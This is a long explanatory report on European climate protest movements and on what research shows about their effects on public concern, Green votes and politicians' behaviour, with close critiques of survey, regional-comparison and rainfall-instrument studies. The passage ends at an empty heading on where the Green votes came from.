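# Effects of Climate Protest Movements on Public Opinion and Policy

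## What are the climate protest movements, and how can their effects be measured?

Climate protest movements are organised groups of citizens who press governments and companies to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. They march, strike from school, block roads and mines, and go to court. Environmental campaigning is much older, but the present wave began in 2018. That year, pupils in Sweden and then across Europe skipped lessons to protest, and a British group, Extinction Rebellion, started occupying streets and bridges. By the end of 2019 millions of people had taken part, and climate change had become a leading political issue in several European countries.

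It is harder to say how much of that change the protests caused. Social scientists have measured changes in news coverage, public worry, votes and politicians' behaviour around the time of the protests, but they know much more about the effects on attention than about those on laws or emissions. The question also interests campaigners in other fields, including some who fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. They want to know whether protest can slow that process.

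### The groups

Ende Gelände, a German network whose name means roughly "here and no further", has sent large crowds into open-cast mines since 2015 to demand an immediate end to coal. Participants stop the digging by standing in front of the excavators. After 2022 the network turned to regional campaigns and argued internally about the war in Gaza. *Ende Gelände's new beginning* (Swift, 2026), written by a climate activist, describes the network's return to national action at a camp in the town of Hamm in May and June 2026, where it targeted gas and arms rather than coal. About 2,000 people came, and some 1,500 of them joined blockades of a steel plant that supplies tank production, a pipeline maker and the sites of gas power stations.

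Fridays for Future began in August 2018, when Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg sat outside her country's parliament instead of going to school. The movement asks governments to keep their policies consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Its method is the school strike, a peaceful march during school hours that needs large numbers to make news. In 2019, up to 1.4 million people took part in Germany, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*. More than six million joined that year's day of action worldwide, according to Siebler, Schmidt and colleagues, who reviewed the movement shortly before its fifth anniversary. They write that turnout had begun to fall even before the pandemic, because school strikes had become ordinary and journalists had lost interest. The strikes continue on a smaller scale. In *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*,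 Gräff and Böhm (2026) counted 3,000 people in Hamburg on 13 November 2026, during the UN climate conference in Antalya, and reported that marches in Hamburg and Bremen drew fewer people than they once did.

Extinction Rebellion started in London in October 2018 with three demands: that the government "tell the truth" about the climate, bring net emissions to zero by 2025, and let a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly chosen people who deliberate and recommend policy, work out the details. Its tactic was mass arrest, and in April 2019 its supporters held several junctions and a bridge in central London for more than a week while police arrested over a thousand of them. At the start of 2023 the British group announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and try to gather large lawful crowds instead. Some supporters were accused of breaking windows at the newspaper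 publisher News UK before that change, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *News UK window-breakers trial postponed* (2025) reports that the court moved their trial to 16 November 2026, about four and a half years after the event.

The groups that followed were smaller and asked for less. Insulate Britain, an offshoot of Extinction Rebellion, sat down on motorways around London from September 2021 and demanded that the government pay to insulate homes. Its roadblocks had largely ended by winter, and many of the people behind them moved on to Just Stop Oil, which launched in February 2022 and demanded only an end to new oil and gas licences. Just Stop Oil blocked roads, marched slowly through traffic, threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and sprayed orange powder on Stonehenge. Police had arrested its supporters more than 2,000 times by spring 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's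 *No more protests from green group that painted Stonehenge*.

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests, writing, "At the end of April we will be hanging up the hi vis" (Nicholls, 2025, *Just Stop Oil to stop throwing soup at paintings, end disruptive protest*). The government had by then committed to issuing no new oil and gas licences. Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* reports that about 60 activists blocked the road outside Parliament on 2 September 2026, some of them glued to it, because the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had raised the possibility of more extraction from the North Sea. The group now also wants Britain to reject all further oil and gas developments and back a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. It has returned under tighter legal restrictions, including a ban on "cumulative disruption". *Where Are the Climate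 Protests?* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Liberty, a British human rights group, argued in August 2026 that the new restrictions were silencing climate protest.

Germany's counterpart was Last Generation. It first appeared in the summer of 2021, when a handful of young people went on hunger strike in Berlin to force a public meeting with the candidates for chancellor. From 2022, its members glued themselves to roads and blocked airports. Their demands, such as a motorway speed limit and a citizens' council on climate policy, were modest compared with their tactics. Berlin police counted 550 of the group's protests in the capital in 2023, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's Last Generation climate activists announce strategy change, ditch roadblock protests*, and prosecutors there opened 3,700 proceedings in two years. The group had an estimated 500 to 600 members, the German broadcaster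 DW reported in 2024. Last Generation stopped using glue in its protests in January 2024, won 0.3% of the vote in that June's European election, and dropped its name in December. Its co-founder Carla Hinrichs explained the name change by saying that nobody could still be sure the world hadn't reached the climate's tipping points, in an interview cited in Clean Energy Wire's *German Last Generation climate activist group drops name*.

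The Last Generation dissolved in early 2025, according to The Ecologist's *After the 'Last Generation'*, which describes two successor projects. One paints its own cycle lanes and lets the air out of the tyres of large cars. The other, New Generation, blockaded the headquarters of the Springer publishing house in 2025 and backed a day of protests by school pupils in October 2026, according to *Ehemalige Klimakleber unterstützen Schülerproteste* (2026). Kühn (2026), in *Prozess gegen die Letzte Generation*, expects the first trial of Last Generation members for forming a criminal organisation to open in Munich in March 2027, with seven defendants.

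Just Stop Oil and Last Generation both belonged to the A22 Network, an alliance formed in 2022 and named after April of that year. Its members worked in different countries but followed the same strategy. Each was a small group that made one concrete demand and sought to cause repeated disruption until the government gave in. The French member demanded home renovation, and the Swedish one demanded the restoration of wetlands. Much of the money came from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American non-profit founded in 2019 that makes grants to disruptive climate groups. The fund also publishes summaries of research on whether such groups succeed, which this report later treats with caution.

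Lawsuits are a third form of pressure, alongside marches and disruption. In April 2021, Fridays for Future activists helped win a case in which Germany's highest court found the national climate law inadequate.

### From protest to policy

Success depends on what a protest is for. Oscar Berglund, in a chapter of Jones and Youngs (2024), *Civic Activism in an Intensifying Climate Crisis*, sorts climate protests by aim. Some people try to stop the damage directly, as Ende Gelände did in the mines. Others mainly want media attention. The drivers stuck behind a Just Stop Oil blockade had no say over oil licences, and the blockade was a way to get the demand in front of everybody else. Still other protesters want to make polluting companies disreputable and raise their costs. Many actions do more than one of these things, but only the direct kind can reduce emissions without help from anyone in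 power, and Fisher and Nasrin (2020), in *Climate activism and its effects*, found that activism with a direct effect on emissions takes few forms. Most protest has to work through politics, along a chain like this one:

protest → news coverage → salience → concern → votes → politicians' behaviour → law → emissions

Journalists report the protest. That raises *salience*, meaning how prominent climate change is in the news and in people's minds compared with other issues. Some people then express more *concern*, saying that they worry about climate change or worry about it more than before. Some of those vote differently. Politicians notice and adjust their positions to keep voters' support. *Activism*, a strategy paper by Giving Green, an organisation that advises climate donors, treats this step as central. Parliament passes a law, and if officials enforce it, emissions fall. *Policy support*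 means agreement with a particular measure, such as a ban on new oil licences. It differs from concern, because a person can worry a great deal about the climate and still oppose a tax on petrol.

The chain can break at any point. For Just Stop Oil it broke near the start, because coverage made the group famous without conveying its message. In July 2023, pollsters found that the great majority of the British public knew of the group and had a view of it, but none of the people they interviewed could state its demand. Berglund cites polls in which 68% of Britons viewed Just Stop Oil unfavourably and 16% favourably, with 72% and 19% for Last Generation in Germany. Those figures measure opinion of the protesters, not whether people had become more or less worried about the climate or more or less willing to ban new drilling. Much of the public argument about disruptive protest confuses opinion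 of the protesters with opinion on climate change and policy.

The salience of climate change can also fall while concern about it stays the same. During an energy crisis, people who are as worried about the climate as ever may rank the cost of living first and no longer base their vote on climate.

Politicians can debate an issue without acting on it. Political scientists divide policy-making into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the law and carrying it out, and protest seems to have most of its effect on the agenda. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* mentions studies of the American environmental movement in which protest led to more congressional hearings but had little effect on the final outcome. The review also describes a study by McAdam and Su of the Vietnam War protests, which found that large demonstrations led Congress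 to hold more votes on the war but did not help the peace side in those votes, or even hurt it. Disruptive protests, many of them violent, were associated with more pro-peace voting but fewer votes on the war. Measuring only how often Congress took up the war would miss the link between disruptive protests and pro-peace voting.

Policy changes are also an inconclusive measure of a movement's effects. By early 2025, the government had committed to Just Stop Oil's central demand, but 17 months after retiring, the group resumed campaigning to defend that commitment.

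An effect need not pass through every link. Politicians watch the news and may react to a protest before voters change their minds. Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians fictional news stories about protests, and the politicians moved towards the protesters' position, most of all when the crowd was large and its message united. The Climate Emergency Fund also argues that a sudden jump in public support can matter more than a high level of support, because politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time and a jump gets their attention. The idea is plausible, but it makes effects harder to measure, because a protest could influence a law while surveys of the public find almost no effect.

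### Why correlation misleads

Places and periods with more climate protest usually have greener public opinion and laws, but this correlation doesn't show how much the protests caused, because rising concern also produces protests. People march because they are worried, and organisers call marches in towns where they expect a crowd. A heatwave, an alarming scientific report or an approaching election can also increase both protest and concern, even if neither affects the other.

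Muñoz and colleagues found that American states with more frequent climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after they adjusted for residents' political leanings. Protest may be part of the explanation. But that adjustment does not account for differences in universities and industry, and a state with many universities and little heavy industry would probably have had both more protesters and lower emissions even if the protests had no effect.

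The bias can also make protests look counterproductive. Just Stop Oil returned in September 2026 because the government was wavering on oil. A researcher who compared the dates of protests and policy changes would see disruption alongside a weaker climate policy, but it would be a mistake to blame the blockade. Ideally, researchers would observe the same country in the same month without the protest. Since that is impossible, they rely mostly on four substitutes.

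### Four ways to isolate an effect

**Comparing people interviewed before and after.** A large survey often takes weeks to complete. If a protest happens during that time, some people will have answered just before it and others just after, mostly because of how the interviews were scheduled. In a before-after survey design, the researcher subtracts the early group's average answer from the late group's. The method needs no laboratory, and it captures responses to the protest as people experienced it, for example through television, arguments at work or a delayed bus.

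The main weakness of comparing surveys from just before and just after a protest is that other events happen in the same weeks. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a rough version of this design, based on YouGov polls. The share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% before Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 protests to 29% immediately afterwards. But in the same fortnight the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change and Thunberg spoke to politicians in Westminster, so the polls cannot show how much of this very large rise was due to the protests. Researchers can narrow the window to a few days, or average over many protests so that the effects of unrelated events cancel out. They also have to check that people who answer a survey promptly resemble those who answer only after several reminders. Comparing adjacent weeks also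 cannot show whether an effect lasts until the next election.

One method compares changes over time in towns or constituencies that had protests with changes in those that did not. If the green vote rose in both groups but rose more in the protest towns, the difference between the two rises is the estimated effect of the protests. Because each place is compared with its own past, permanent differences between places, such as a university city and a farming district, do not affect the estimate.

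The comparison still assumes that the two sets of places would have moved in parallel without any protests, which no one can check directly. If Fridays for Future set up groups mainly in towns that were already turning greener, the estimated effect of the strikes will include a trend that began before them. The comparison can also understate the effect, because millions of people who live nowhere near a march see it on the evening news. It cancels out any effect the protests had on the whole country at once, which for a movement as famous as the school strikes may have been most of it.

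Fewer people march in the rain, and organisers who plan a protest weeks ahead can't control the weather. Researchers can therefore use rain as an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes turnout and, they assume, affects the outcome only through turnout. The best-known example is a study of the Tea Party, an American anti-tax movement whose rallies on 15 April 2009 met rain in some counties and dry weather in others. Madestam and colleagues found that members of Congress from districts with larger rallies voted more conservatively afterwards. A German team has since used the same method to study the school strikes.

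An invented example shows the arithmetic. Turnout differs from town to town, and the standard deviation is a measure of how widely it typically varies. Suppose that rain on the day of the strike cuts turnout by half a standard deviation, and that in the next election the green vote in rained-on towns is 0.2 percentage points lower than in dry ones. If the rain worked only through turnout, then half a standard deviation of turnout is worth 0.2 points, and a full one is worth twice that:

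effect of turnout = (change in vote) ÷ (change in turnout) = (−0.2) ÷ (−0.5) = 0.4 points per standard deviation

The inference fails if rain affects the vote other than through protest turnout. This is a particular risk with climate protests because weather affects how much people worry about climate change. Rain on a Friday during a drought may ease that worry as well as keep people away from the march. If the reduced worry accounted for 0.05 of the 0.2 points, protest turnout would account for only 0.15, and the true effect would be 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 0.3 points. Rainy regions may also differ from dry ones in income or farming, so careful researchers compare each place with its own normal weather for the date. They also check that rain on days without a protest has no effect on the vote.

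Using rain to estimate a protest's effect is even less reliable when rain barely reduces turnout. If rain cut turnout by only 0.05 standard deviations, the researcher would have to divide its estimated effect on the vote by 0.05, so an error of 0.02 points would appear as a protest effect of 0.4 points even if the protest had no effect. Even when the method works, it measures only the effect of a larger march compared with a smaller one, where the difference is people who stay home when it rains. The result does not apply to a town where nobody called a march, or to sixty people glued to a road outside Parliament, who would presumably have come whatever the weather.

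**Survey experiments.** The fourth approach gives researchers more control but doesn't study real events. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different descriptions of a protest, such as a peaceful march or a blocked motorway, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the description. Researchers can also separate the effects of features that always occur together in real protests, such as the tactic and the demand.

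The weakness of these experiments is that reading one paragraph in a questionnaire is not much like living through a campaign. People encounter a protest repeatedly over weeks, in newspapers that take different sides, and small effects may build up or wear off. Feinberg and colleagues, who used such experiments to study "extreme" tactics, acknowledged that the controlled setting removed much of the real-world context. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, also warns that people who have just read about a roadblock and then answered questions about how disruptive it was may rate the protesters lower while becoming more concerned about the issue itself.

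These objections are fair, but the bias could run either way. An experiment in which respondents read a single paragraph could overstate their irritation, because the paragraph describes the blocked road in isolation, or understate it, because the blockade never made them late for work. The same doubts apply to experiments whose results favor the protesters. Since the four designs have different weaknesses, an effect found with two or three of them is more credible than one found with a single method, however large the sample.

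### What fifty studies add up to

*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey of this research, reviewed 50 studies and graded the evidence for each kind of effect. The Commons Library, an online library for activists, chose the examples below for its summary of the survey.

| What activism may change | Grade | An example among the studies |
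|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Strong | Climate protests drew more coverage than extreme weather at home |
| Public opinion, including concern | Strong | People searched for information online, and more of them had heard of climate organisations |
| Votes | Moderate | German areas with school strikes voted Green somewhat more |
| What politicians say | Moderate | Politicians spoke more about climate change, especially online |
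| Company finances | Moderate | Carbon-intensive firms lost market value, often only briefly |
| Policy | Suggestive | Britain adopted an insulation scheme after Insulate Britain's protests |
| Emissions and pollution | Suggestive | Areas with more environmental activism in the 1970s had cleaner air decades later |

The grades fall steadily along the chain. They describe how sure one can be that an effect exists, not how big it is, so a very well-documented effect may still amount to only one percentage point. Effects on policy are graded "suggestive" because they are hard to measure, not because researchers looked for them and found none. A survey company can measure concern every week, but a national climate law passes only every few years and has dozens of causes, and there are too few such laws for the methods above. Most of the 50 studies therefore stop at intermediate outcomes such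 as opinion, and very few followed people long enough to see whether the change lasted. Thomas-Walters and colleagues add that the shift in opinion, which receives their strongest grade, varies with the context and the tactics.

Summaries written for campaigners tend to omit that condition. The Commons Library says that "Climate activism generally works," a stronger claim than any in the abstract it summarises. The Climate Emergency Fund has a more direct interest, since it raises money for disruptive protest and also reviews the evidence on whether such protest succeeds. Its review is useful and cites real studies, but it applies its scepticism unevenly. It calls the research on real-world effects "clear" and reserves the warning "Proceed With Caution" for experiments, which produced most of the unfavourable findings. It reports results like the one on state emissions without comment. To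 its credit, the fund does flag a problem with its most impressive statistic, that 50 of the 54 movements in a set of leading journal articles had some positive influence. Many of those articles covered very large movements, such as the labour and civil rights movements, and scholars seldom write about campaigns that quickly failed.

The evidence is also geographically limited. Most of the studies come from Germany, Britain and the United States, which have competitive elections, independent courts and a press that covers protests. Several of the steps by which protest could affect opinion and policy depend on these conditions. Hungarian climate activists told Clean Energy Wire that motorway blockades and attacks on artworks would backfire in their country because of its conservative society, biased media and, at the time, increasingly authoritarian government. They may well have been right,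 but almost none of the 50 studies comes from a country where their prediction could be tested.

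## Did the school strikes make more people worry about climate change?

The school strikes probably made slightly more people in Germany worry about climate change. The share of people with any worry about it was about one percentage point higher in the two weeks after a large strike than in the two weeks before. This estimate comes from *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024), which applied the before-after survey design to five years of German interviews.

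### One point in two weeks

The interviews come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households every year since 1984 and now covers about 15,000. Interviewers work throughout the year and ask respondents how concerned they are about the consequences of climate change. Respondents choose one of three answers, and Brehm and Gruhl counted them as concerned if they reported some concern or a lot.

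They then looked for protests that most Germans could have heard about. They counted a protest if it appeared on the evening news of either main public broadcaster. Nineteen qualified between 2016 and 2020: six global strikes by Fridays for Future, eleven actions by Ende Gelände and two by Extinction Rebellion. Two of the strikes fell within days of an Ende Gelände action, and they treated each pair as one event. They compared answers from the 14 days before each event with answers from the 14 days after, 24,535 observations in all. They adjusted for respondents' age, education, income and politics, and for unusual weather.

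Concern rose by 1.2 percentage points on average, with a margin of error from roughly 0.3 to 2.1. Because 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015, this rise means that about one in sixteen of the rest began to worry. Brehm and Gruhl cite an earlier study in which a markedly dry or hot spell raised environmental concern by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

The result held up well in the researchers' checks. They found no effect when they used invented protest dates. After the real protests, worries about immigration, pensions and jobs didn't change, but worry about crime rose by 1.1 points. This may be because people had seen television coverage of protesters breaking the law, or it may be chance, since the researchers tested nine other worries. They adjusted for federal elections and UN climate conferences but not for the European election of 26 May 2019, which came two days after a global strike.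 That election can't explain the average effect, however, because leaving out any single event still gave an estimate of at least 1.0.

The share of people with no concern about climate change fell by 1.24 percentage points. The shares with some concern and with a lot of concern each rose by around 0.6 points, but neither rise was distinguishable from zero. Brehm and Gruhl conclude that protests changed whether people worried, but not how much. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because the estimate for the most worried group is so imprecise that a rise of two points would also fit the data. The study also compares different people before and after a protest, so it can't show whether any individual's views changed.

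No group became significantly less concerned. The estimated rise was largest among right-leaning respondents (3.0 points, compared with 1.7 among left-leaning respondents), but the samples were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the effect shrinks, and how long it lasts

Protests raised concern more when fewer people were already worried. The effect was about 1.4 percentage points smaller for every ten-point increase in prior concern. When 90% of people were already concerned, a protest added 0.8 points, which implies it would add about 2.2 points if 80% were.

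Much of this is arithmetic. At 90%, only half as many unconcerned people remain as at 80%, so a protest that persuaded the same fraction of them would add 1.1 points instead of 2.2. The estimated effect falls a little further than that. Brehm and Gruhl suggest that the last holdouts may reject climate science outright, or may simply miss the news. (Unconcerned respondents were slightly less likely to read a newspaper regularly.)

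Chance may also explain part of the slope. The researchers used the same pre-protest interviews to measure prior concern and to calculate the rise, and they had only about 740 of these interviews per event on average. If the people interviewed before a protest happened to be less worried about the climate than the population as a whole, prior concern would look low and the rise would look large, even if the protest had no unusual effect.

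Concern about climate change was still significantly higher five to six weeks after a protest, though not in the third and fourth weeks. When the researchers widened the comparison to 90 days on either side of a protest, the estimate remained 1.3 points. They had 11,923 interviews from the first two weeks after a protest but only 481 from the seventh and eighth weeks, so their week-by-week estimates provide little evidence about whether the newly worried were still worried two months later.

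### Strikes compared with civil disobedience

The estimated effect was 0.98 points for the school strikes and 1.62 points for civil disobedience by Ende Gelände and Extinction Rebellion. The published significance levels imply ranges of about 0 to 2 points for the strikes and 0.5 to 2.8 points for disobedience, so each estimate falls within the other's range. The 0.64-point difference is smaller than its expected measurement error, so it doesn't show that disobedience works better.

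Timing also complicates the comparison. Five of the Ende Gelände actions took place before the first global strike, in years when fewer Germans were worried about climate change and any protest had more people left to persuade. Even a clear gap between the two figures might therefore be due to timing rather than tactics.

The label "civil disobedience" also covers milder actions than many readers will imagine. Seven of the 13 actions blocked a coal mine or a power plant, four were demonstrations or camps, and just one blocked city roads, so few commuters were delayed. Brehm and Gruhl say their data cannot show the effects of activists gluing themselves to streets or throwing liquids at paintings. Later experiments have tested survey respondents' reactions to these tactics.

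### A study that found nothing

*Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025), a working paper, uses the same survey to study Last Generation, whose activists glued themselves to roads. It finds no statistically significant effect on worry about the climate or on support for the Green Party. The two studies measured quite different things, so their apparent disagreement may not be real.

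| | Brehm and Gruhl | Streyczek |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | 19 that made the national evening news, 2016–2020 | 29 isolated Last Generation protests, 2022 |
| Comparison | The whole country, 14 days before and after | Places with a protest against places without one, over the same 28 days |
| Sample | 24,535 observations | 1,068 people in places with a protest |
| Outcome | Any concern about climate change | The highest level of worry about it |
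| Estimate | +1.2 points (about 0.3 to 2.1) | +3.2 points (about −6 to +12) |

Streyczek's estimate is the larger of the two, but it is statistically insignificant because its margin of error is wide enough to include a big rise, no change or a considerable fall. The estimated 1.3-point rise in Green support is similarly imprecise.

The sample is small for two reasons. About half of Last Generation's 2022 protests took place before May, when most of that year's interviews began. Streyczek also kept only protests with no other action by the group in the same area in the two weeks before or after, which must have excluded most of its protests in Berlin, where it was active on 53 days that year.

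Streyczek also compared each protest area with places elsewhere on the same days, a difference that a bigger sample would not remove. Any effect that national news spread across the whole country cancels out in this comparison. The typical Last Generation protest in 2022 had ten participants and depended on journalists to reach anyone else, so the method excludes most of the effect the group was trying to have. The null result on high worry is also unsurprising, because Brehm and Gruhl found no clear change in that category either.

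Streyczek found that Green support and environmental worry rose one or two days before Last Generation activists appeared and fell back within about three days. Green support rose only among people who read the news daily or had named a preferred party in earlier years. It rose among city residents and fell among rural residents. Last Generation seldom announced its blockades, so people were probably not reacting to advance publicity. Streyczek suspects that some news story moved opinion in certain cities and also prompted activists there to act.

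If that is right, a simple before-after comparison of such protests could credit activists with a change that began without them. This is less likely for the global strikes, because organisers set their dates well ahead. The spike may also be noise. With 1,068 people spread over four weeks, each daily figure comes from around 40 respondents in the protest areas, and Streyczek warns against reading much into isolated significant days. The 2023 interviews should help, because recorded protests tripled that year, from 154 to 465.

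A Canadian project is studying how local protests affect a broader set of outcomes, including behaviour and support for climate policy. It combines a national survey that followed people from 2022 to 2023 with a list of protests that language models extracted from news reports, according to the University of Cambridge's *Uncovering the Impact of Environmental Protests on Climate Change Attitudes*. The project description gives no results.

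### A few days of searching

Outside Germany, the best evidence is about attention to climate change rather than worry. In *Global climate marches sharply raise attention to climate change*, Sisco, Pianta and colleagues counted Google searches for "climate change" and "global warming" from 2015 to 2019 in 46 countries, home to about 41% of the world's population. In the weeks of the two largest strikes, in March and September 2019, searches rose by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. That is 61% of the rise during the 2015 Paris climate summit, and about 27 times the effect of a temperature one degree further above normal. The 2018 UN climate conference in Katowice produced no detectable rise.

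News coverage explains some of the marches' effect. In the six countries with media data, the estimated effect of a march shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the amount of climate news.

The rise in searches was brief. On the day of the March strike, searches were 1.35 standard deviations above their usual level. The figure fell to 0.72 the next day and 0.24 by the fourth day, and on the fifth it was indistinguishable from normal. After the September strikes, searches took a week to return to normal. These figures overstate the rise in a typical country, because Sisco and colleagues calculated them only for the nine countries in March and 25 in September where searches peaked around the strike.

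Search data also don't show who was searching. They may have been people who already cared about the climate and wanted to read about the march. The Climate Emergency Fund goes well beyond the study when it writes that the strikes increased the perceived risk of the climate crisis. Sisco and colleagues did not measure perceived risk. They suggested that marches might prompt searches because, according to a psychological theory, strong feelings, a sense of risk and social pressure lead people to look for information.

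### The jump of 2019

German opinion polls seem to show a much larger rise in concern. In the Politbarometer, a long-running poll held every couple of weeks, voters name the country's two most important problems. *Umwelteinstellungen in Deutschland von 1971 bis 2019* (2020), a review by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), reports that around 10% named the environment or the energy transition at the start of 2019. The share reached 45% by June and 59% at the end of September, just after the largest strike. The agency found no comparable rise in the poll's history.

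The poll measures how many people rank climate change among their top two issues, not how many worry about it. More than four in five Germans were already concerned, so that share could rise hugely if they ranked the issue higher, even if very few other people started to worry.

The strikes certainly affected the series. The share naming the environment rose 23 points around the strike of 20 September and another seven, from a lower level, around the strike of 29 November. But several other things happening at the time could also have contributed to these rises.

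The rise began before the global strikes. In the agency's own surveys, where a different sample was asked a similar question, the share naming the environment or climate went from 16% in September 2018 to 29% that December, three months before the first global strike. Germany had just had a summer of extreme heat and drought, and in the Politbarometer the share had briefly tripled in August 2018, from 4% to 12%. Some of the growth came from mentions of environmental problems other than climate, which doubled between September 2018 and June 2019, when Germans were also arguing about traffic pollution and dying insects.

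Voters could name only two problems, so the environment also gained when concern about another problem faded. The share naming migration fell from 61% in June 2018 to 16% at the end of 2019. The German government also presented its package of climate measures on 20 September 2019, which would have dominated the news even without a school strike that day. Public worry about the climate also made the strikes larger.

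The September spike is the part of the jump most plausibly due to the strike, together with the government's announcement, but within weeks the share had fallen back to 35%, about where it had been before. The slower climb from 10% to nearly 40% lasted. The strikes very likely contributed to that climb, but Umweltbundesamt doubts that any single cause could explain so large a change, and nobody has worked out how much of it the strikes caused.

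### What happened to salience afterwards

Climate remained a leading public concern in Germany during the pandemic. The German energy think tank Agora Energiewende charted the Politbarometer polls in *Klimaschutz und Energiewende bleiben auch 2020*, which shows climate and energy ranking behind only the virus in 2020. In a separate 2021 survey by the research institute RWI, more than 59% of respondents placed climate change among the two most pressing issues.

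Climate also remained a leading concern during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Agora Energiewende's *Wichtigste Themen für die Deutschen im Zeitverlauf 2022*, which uses YouGov polls, shows it among the top two issues in every month covered. But by 2025 the RWI figure had dropped to about 32%, and the economy had overtaken climate with 37% (Wehrmann, 2026, *Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate*). In June 2026 the economy led another national poll, with migration second (Reddig, 2026, *ARD-»DeutschlandTrend«: Wirtschaft löst Migration als zentrale Sorge der Deutschen ab*).

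Concern has declined more slowly. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Soziales Nachhaltigkeitsbarometer der Transformation 2026* (2026) found that worry about climate change had eased "somewhat" over several years, as had support for many specific measures. But in November 2025, 57% of Germans still called climate change a great or very great threat to the country, according to Table.Briefings' *Meinungen der Bundesbürger zur Klimapolitik* (2025). Only 13% saw no threat, compared with 43% of supporters of the far-right AfD.

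The share of people willing to accept lower economic growth to protect the climate also fell, from nearly 65% in 2022 to 52% in late 2025, Wehrmann reports. Approval of the energy transition in general remained high in the same survey, according to RWI's *SÖP* (2026), so people seem to still support the goal but to be more wary of its economic cost.

In August 2026, climate and energy returned to the top of the Politbarometer for the first time in three years. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot topic, widespread support* (2026) links the return to a very hot summer. The strikes are a less likely cause because they were drawing much smaller crowds than in 2019.

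## Did the school strikes change votes and what politicians said?

In Germany, the Greens gained more votes in places where more people had joined the school strikes, and the strikes probably caused part of that difference. Politicians also talked more about the climate after strikes in their own districts. Both effects were modest, and neither shows that the strikes changed a law.

### Estimating turnout from phone data

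Most strikers were too young to vote, so they could affect elections only by influencing other people. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement*, asked whether the Greens did better in counties where more people joined the strikes. Few crowd counts existed, and nobody had recorded where the marchers lived, so the researchers estimated participation.

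The researchers first listed 3,906 climate protests held in Germany in 2019, using records from local authorities, the movement's website and social media posts. They then obtained data on daily journeys within and between counties, which a company had worked out from the movements of phones on the O2 network. They used days without a protest to calculate how many journeys to expect between each pair of counties, and counted any surplus on a protest day as participation. For example, if 10,000 journeys normally go from one county to Berlin and 12,000 do on the day of a Berlin strike, they would count 2,000 participants from that county.

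Such a surplus can include shoppers and tourists. But the estimates tracked the authorities' crowd counts where those existed, and the same method detected football fans travelling to away matches.

The researchers added up each county's strike participation in 2019 and compared it with the change in the Green vote since the previous election of the same type. They used 960 results from the European election of May 2019, ten state elections and the federal election of 2021. The Green vote rose by 0.76 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of participation, with a margin of error of 0.23 points either way.

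The accepted manuscript calls the 0.76-point increase a 0.5% rise on the Greens' average share of 15.4%. That must be an error, because 0.76 is about 5% of 15.4. The Green vote rose by 5.9 points in the average county, so differences in local participation explain only a small part of the party's growth. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections* reports that the researchers attributed about 7% of the Greens' gains between 2019 and 2021 to the strikes. Seven per cent of 5.9 points is about 0.4 points, which excludes any votes the strikes won through national news.

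The researchers tested whether people had simply marched in places that were already moving toward the Greens. Adjusting for changes in income, unemployment and age barely altered the estimate. They also checked earlier elections, including those after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, which made the environment a more prominent political issue in Germany. If the counties with many strikers in 2019 simply turn to the Greens whenever the environment is in the news, they should have done so then. They showed no clear sign of it, but the estimate for that period has a margin of error from −0.40 to 0.66 points, so the data don't rule out an earlier shift nearly as large as the one after the strikes.

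### What the rain adds

Fabel and colleagues also used rainfall on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, as an instrumental variable, adjusting for each county's usual rain on that date. Fewer people joined the strike where it rained more, and participation stayed lower there in the following months, perhaps because people who missed the first march never got involved.

| Method | Green gain per standard deviation of participation | Margin of error | P |
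|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing counties, without rain | 0.76 points | 0.53 to 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| Rain, allowing for neighbouring counties | 0.43 points | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.047 |
| Rain, standard two-stage method | 2.34 points | −0.15 to 4.83 | 0.065 |

P is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if participation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

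The standard method uses rain to predict each county's participation, then relates that prediction to the vote. It treats each county as a separate case, but neighbouring counties get the same rain and tend to vote alike, so Fabel and colleagues argue that it probably overstates the effect. Their preferred model lets each county's result depend on results nearby.

The two rain estimates are compatible, because the margin of error around 2.34 includes 0.43. But the estimate changes more than fivefold depending on the model, and only one version is statistically significant, and only barely. The rain results therefore don't establish how large the effect was, and on their own they would be weak evidence that there was one.

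The underlying link between rain and votes is also weak. Where rainfall was one standard deviation higher, the Greens' gain was 0.13 points smaller. The manuscript calls this result significant, although its P value is 0.092. The same amount of rain lowered total participation by only 0.08 standard deviations, so the calculation multiplies any error in the vote figure by about twelve.

Two checks support the researchers' result. Rain on that day in 2019 was unrelated to the Green vote in earlier elections, and when they measured participation per resident, their preferred model gave a similar and more precise estimate of 0.41 points (0.12 to 0.70). A positive local effect is likely, but most of the support for it comes from the simple comparison of counties.

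The researchers' language has become more careful. In the first version of the study, *The Power of Youth*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2022) set out to measure the strikes' "impact". Co-author Maria Waldinger said at the time that the movement had "clearly led to political 'climate change'". The later version's title refers only to a "relationship".

### Where the votes came from

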